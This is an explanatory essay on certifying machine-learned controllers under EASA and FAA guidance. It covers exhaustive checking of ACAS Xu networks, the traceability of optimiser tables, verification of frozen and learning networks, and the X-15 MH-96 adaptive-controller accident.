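In its learning-assurance objective LM-04, EASA asks for numerical bounds on how well a network generalises to inputs outside its training data. If engineers test a network on 10,000 randomly chosen situations and find no errors, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.03 percent. The simplified horizontal collision-avoidance system that Christensen and colleagues studied has about 2.15 million grid points, so the network could still give wrong advisories at up to about 650 of them, and the engineers would not know which. Bounds calculated from learning theory are usually much looser, and EASA acknowledges in its guidance that they are often too loose for large networks.

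A safety net avoids the estimate, because engineers check the network at every grid point and store a correction wherever it disagrees with the table. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies LM-04 with certainty instead of probability. They also map it to objectives LM-10 and IMP-11, which require developers to verify the network against its requirements after training and again after integration. The main requirement here is to agree with the table, and the check covers every case.

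The network was trained and tested on the same data, which it is meant to memorise. The system rounds every measurement to a grid point, so the network never receives a new input. Normally, testing on the training data would be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

The mapping is the researchers' own reading of the objectives. They measured running times on a workstation, so a manufacturer would still have to repeat the check on the aircraft's computer, where rounding could change a few advisories. Proposed Issue 03 also divides LM-04 into a bound predicted in advance and one confirmed afterwards. A safety net meets the requirement for the confirmed bound, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that learning theory is still too loose to provide the predicted bound for large networks.

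Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, which would point to Level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept machine learning at Levels A or B. A network could therefore be ineligible even if engineers have checked its every output, while a less critical network with only statistical evidence could qualify.

### Whether the optimiser's table is traceable

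A critic of the legal line might say that the table is no more traceable than the network that copies it. Nobody wrote a requirement for each of its hundreds of millions of entries. Measuring code coverage also reveals little about the table, because a few lookups run all of the lookup code.

The critic is right about reasons but wrong about checking, because an assessor can check any score by repeating one step of the optimiser's calculation. Suppose a turn carries a penalty of 5 points and leads to a situation scored 10 with probability 0.8 or one scored 40 with probability 0.2. The turn's score must then be 5 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 21. The assessor needs only the aircraft model, the penalties and a few other scores to check this, and does not have to trust the optimiser. No similar calculation gives the correct value of one weight, because training adjusts all the weights together to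 reduce the total error.

However, the only reason this calculation gives for turning left in a particular encounter is that turning left has the lowest average penalty. An engineer learns less from the entry 21 than from the rule "brake if the gap is below 27 metres".

Regulators can also make the table traceable by declaring it to be the formal specification. Christensen and colleagues treat it this way, which makes every entry a requirement. The question is then whether the specification is right, and Jeannin and colleagues found unsafe advisories in an airliner version of the table. A manufacturer could likewise declare a frozen network to be the specification, and an assessor would have equally good reason to ask for evidence that it was safe.

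### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA will at first approve only learned systems. EASA similarly says that certified systems may not learn during operation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on NPA 2025-07. Manufacturers may retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

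A proof about a frozen network covers one set of weights. Changing even one weight produces a different function, to which the proof may not apply. If the weights change during a flight, nobody has verified the controller flying the aircraft.

Checking a new version of a small network can take little computing. At the 2026 competition's limit of 116 seconds per case, the best tools could run all 186 ACAS Xu cases in sequence in at most six hours. Christensen and colleagues measured about 20 microseconds per decision for their horizontal system and 46 for their vertical one. At those speeds, a program could check every grid point in about 43 seconds for the horizontal system and 28 minutes for the vertical one. Training the networks took 77 and 269 hours, respectively.

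The documentation may take more work than the computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA expects an impact analysis even when only the computer running the network changes, and that an earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

### Reusing an old proof

Engineers do not always have to redo the whole proof after an update. One shortcut is to check whether the change fits within the margin left by the old proof. The output of the earlier example network, which returns the distance between two inputs, never exceeds 1. Suppose the limit is 1.1 and an update raises the weight on the first unit's output from 1 to 1.05. That unit's output is never above 1, so the total rises by at most 0.05 and stays below the limit. If the weight rose to 1.2, the same reasoning would allow an increase of up to 0.2, which is more than the margin, so a verifier would have to examine the network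 again.

Another method reuses the old proof's division into cases. Earlier, splitting on the sign of x proved that ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. If an update changes the 2 to 1.9, the same split still works. The output is x + 1 for negative x and 1 − 0.9x for positive x, and neither exceeds 1. Finding a useful split can take a long search, but checking it on similar weights is quick. IVAN, a verifier from 2023, reuses splits in this way, with a reported average speed-up of 3.8 times on ACAS Xu networks.

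Fast checking could allow limited learning during use. Suppose 1,000 warehouse trucks each propose new weights once an hour, and a verifier needs two seconds to check each proposal. One computer could check them all in about 33 minutes and allow only the versions that pass. Each truck would then run a series of frozen, verified networks. This would be much harder if each check were a closed-loop proof that took an hour, as it did with one tool for the quadrotor.

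A proof can also cover every value that learning may produce. Suppose a truck is at distance x from its line and closes a fraction w of that distance at each step, where a learning program may set w anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. The new distance is (1 − w)x, which lies between 0.1x and 0.7x, so the truck gets closer at every step even if w changes each time. This is much harder for a network with thousands of changing weights, because the range of possible behaviour soon becomes too wide to prove anything useful.

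### Hand-written controllers that change themselves

In the truck example, w is a gain, a number that determines how strongly a controller responds to an error. If w were 2.2, the truck would overshoot its line and end up 20 percent further away on the other side, and each further correction would make the swing larger. A similar danger arises when an aircraft descends, because its control surfaces have more effect in thicker air and a gain that was safe at high altitude can become too strong. Because the best gain depends on the conditions, since the 1950s engineers have written controllers that adjust their own gains.

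The X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, flew at altitudes where this effect was extreme. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised its gains until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, and then reduced them.

On November 15, 1967, this aircraft drifted off its heading near its peak altitude and entered a spin at about 230,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, but the MH-96 then began to oscillate violently. Its gains stayed near their maximum when they should have fallen as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. Investigators blamed the loss of heading mainly on distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The controller therefore did not start the accident, but its oscillation prevented a recovery.

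People designed the MH-96's rule for changing its gains, without using training data. A similar controller in a factory machine would probably fall outside the Machinery Regulation's strictest category, which covers self-evolving behaviour only if it uses machine learning. The classification of some modern adaptive controllers is uncertain. Many estimate how a machine responds by fitting a line to recent measurements, which machine-learning textbooks call linear regression.

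Ordinary software also changes after release. In May 2018, Tesla sent its Model 3 cars an update that recalibrated their anti-lock brakes. The magazine Consumer Reports measured a stopping distance from 60 miles per hour of 152 feet before the update and 133 feet after it. A proof that relied on the old braking performance would have needed revision, although the change made the car safer.

A patch differs from learning in use because somebody decides to release it and can test it first. The useful legal question is therefore whether a controller's behaviour can change without a new release. It can for the MH-96 and for a network that keeps learning, but not for a frozen network or a conventional program.

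### The case for separate rules

The best argument for separate rules for learned controllers combines traceability with change after release. A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state, but a person reading a program may notice other problems. An engineer who saw that the Airbus A320's spoilers could depend on a wheel speed of 72 knots might have asked what would happen on a flooded runway. Reading a trained network's weights would not prompt such a question, so unintended behaviour can remain hidden wherever the specification does not cover it. EASA similarly notes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learned from data.

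If a conventional braking program fails on wet roads, developers may need to change only a few lines, and the trace links show which tests to repeat. Retraining a network usually changes all its weights, so improving its braking on wet roads could make it worse on dry ones. Developers then have to produce all the evidence again. This is a good reason to ask for records of data and training that a hand-written program does not need.

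The argument is weaker for large rule sets such as TCAS, where engineers have lost the reasons for some rules. It is also weaker for a small network that engineers can check completely, because they can find every change in its behaviour by rerunning the check.

A law could instead name the properties that cause concern. The table applies two such tests to controllers from this and earlier sections.

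| Controller | Can engineers give a reason for each rule or number? | Can its behaviour change without a new release? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule | Yes | No |
| TCAS | Not for every rule | No |
| Optimiser's table | Only through the calculation that produced it | No |
| Two-unit truck network with calculated weights | Yes | No |
| Frozen network that copies the table | No | No |
| MH-96 | For the adaptation rule, but not for every gain it reaches | Yes |
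| Network that keeps learning | No | Yes |

A controller that failed the first test would need other evidence, such as an exhaustive check, a proof or learning assurance. One that failed the second would need a limit on its changes, a check before each change, or a monitor whose safety proof does not depend on the controller. Manufacturers would face the same tests whether their controllers were hand-written or trained.

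The FAA already leans towards judging the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that ED-324 focuses on the development process, and it wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics of the deployed network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. Deciding whether a controller has "a reason for each number" takes more judgement than deciding whether it was "trained on data", and a small manufacturer may prefer the simpler test. A regulator could keep training as the initial trigger for closer examination and let a manufacturer avoid the extra duties by showing that its network is traceable or completely checked. It would still need a separate rule for hand-written controllers that adapt, because a trigger based on training would miss them.
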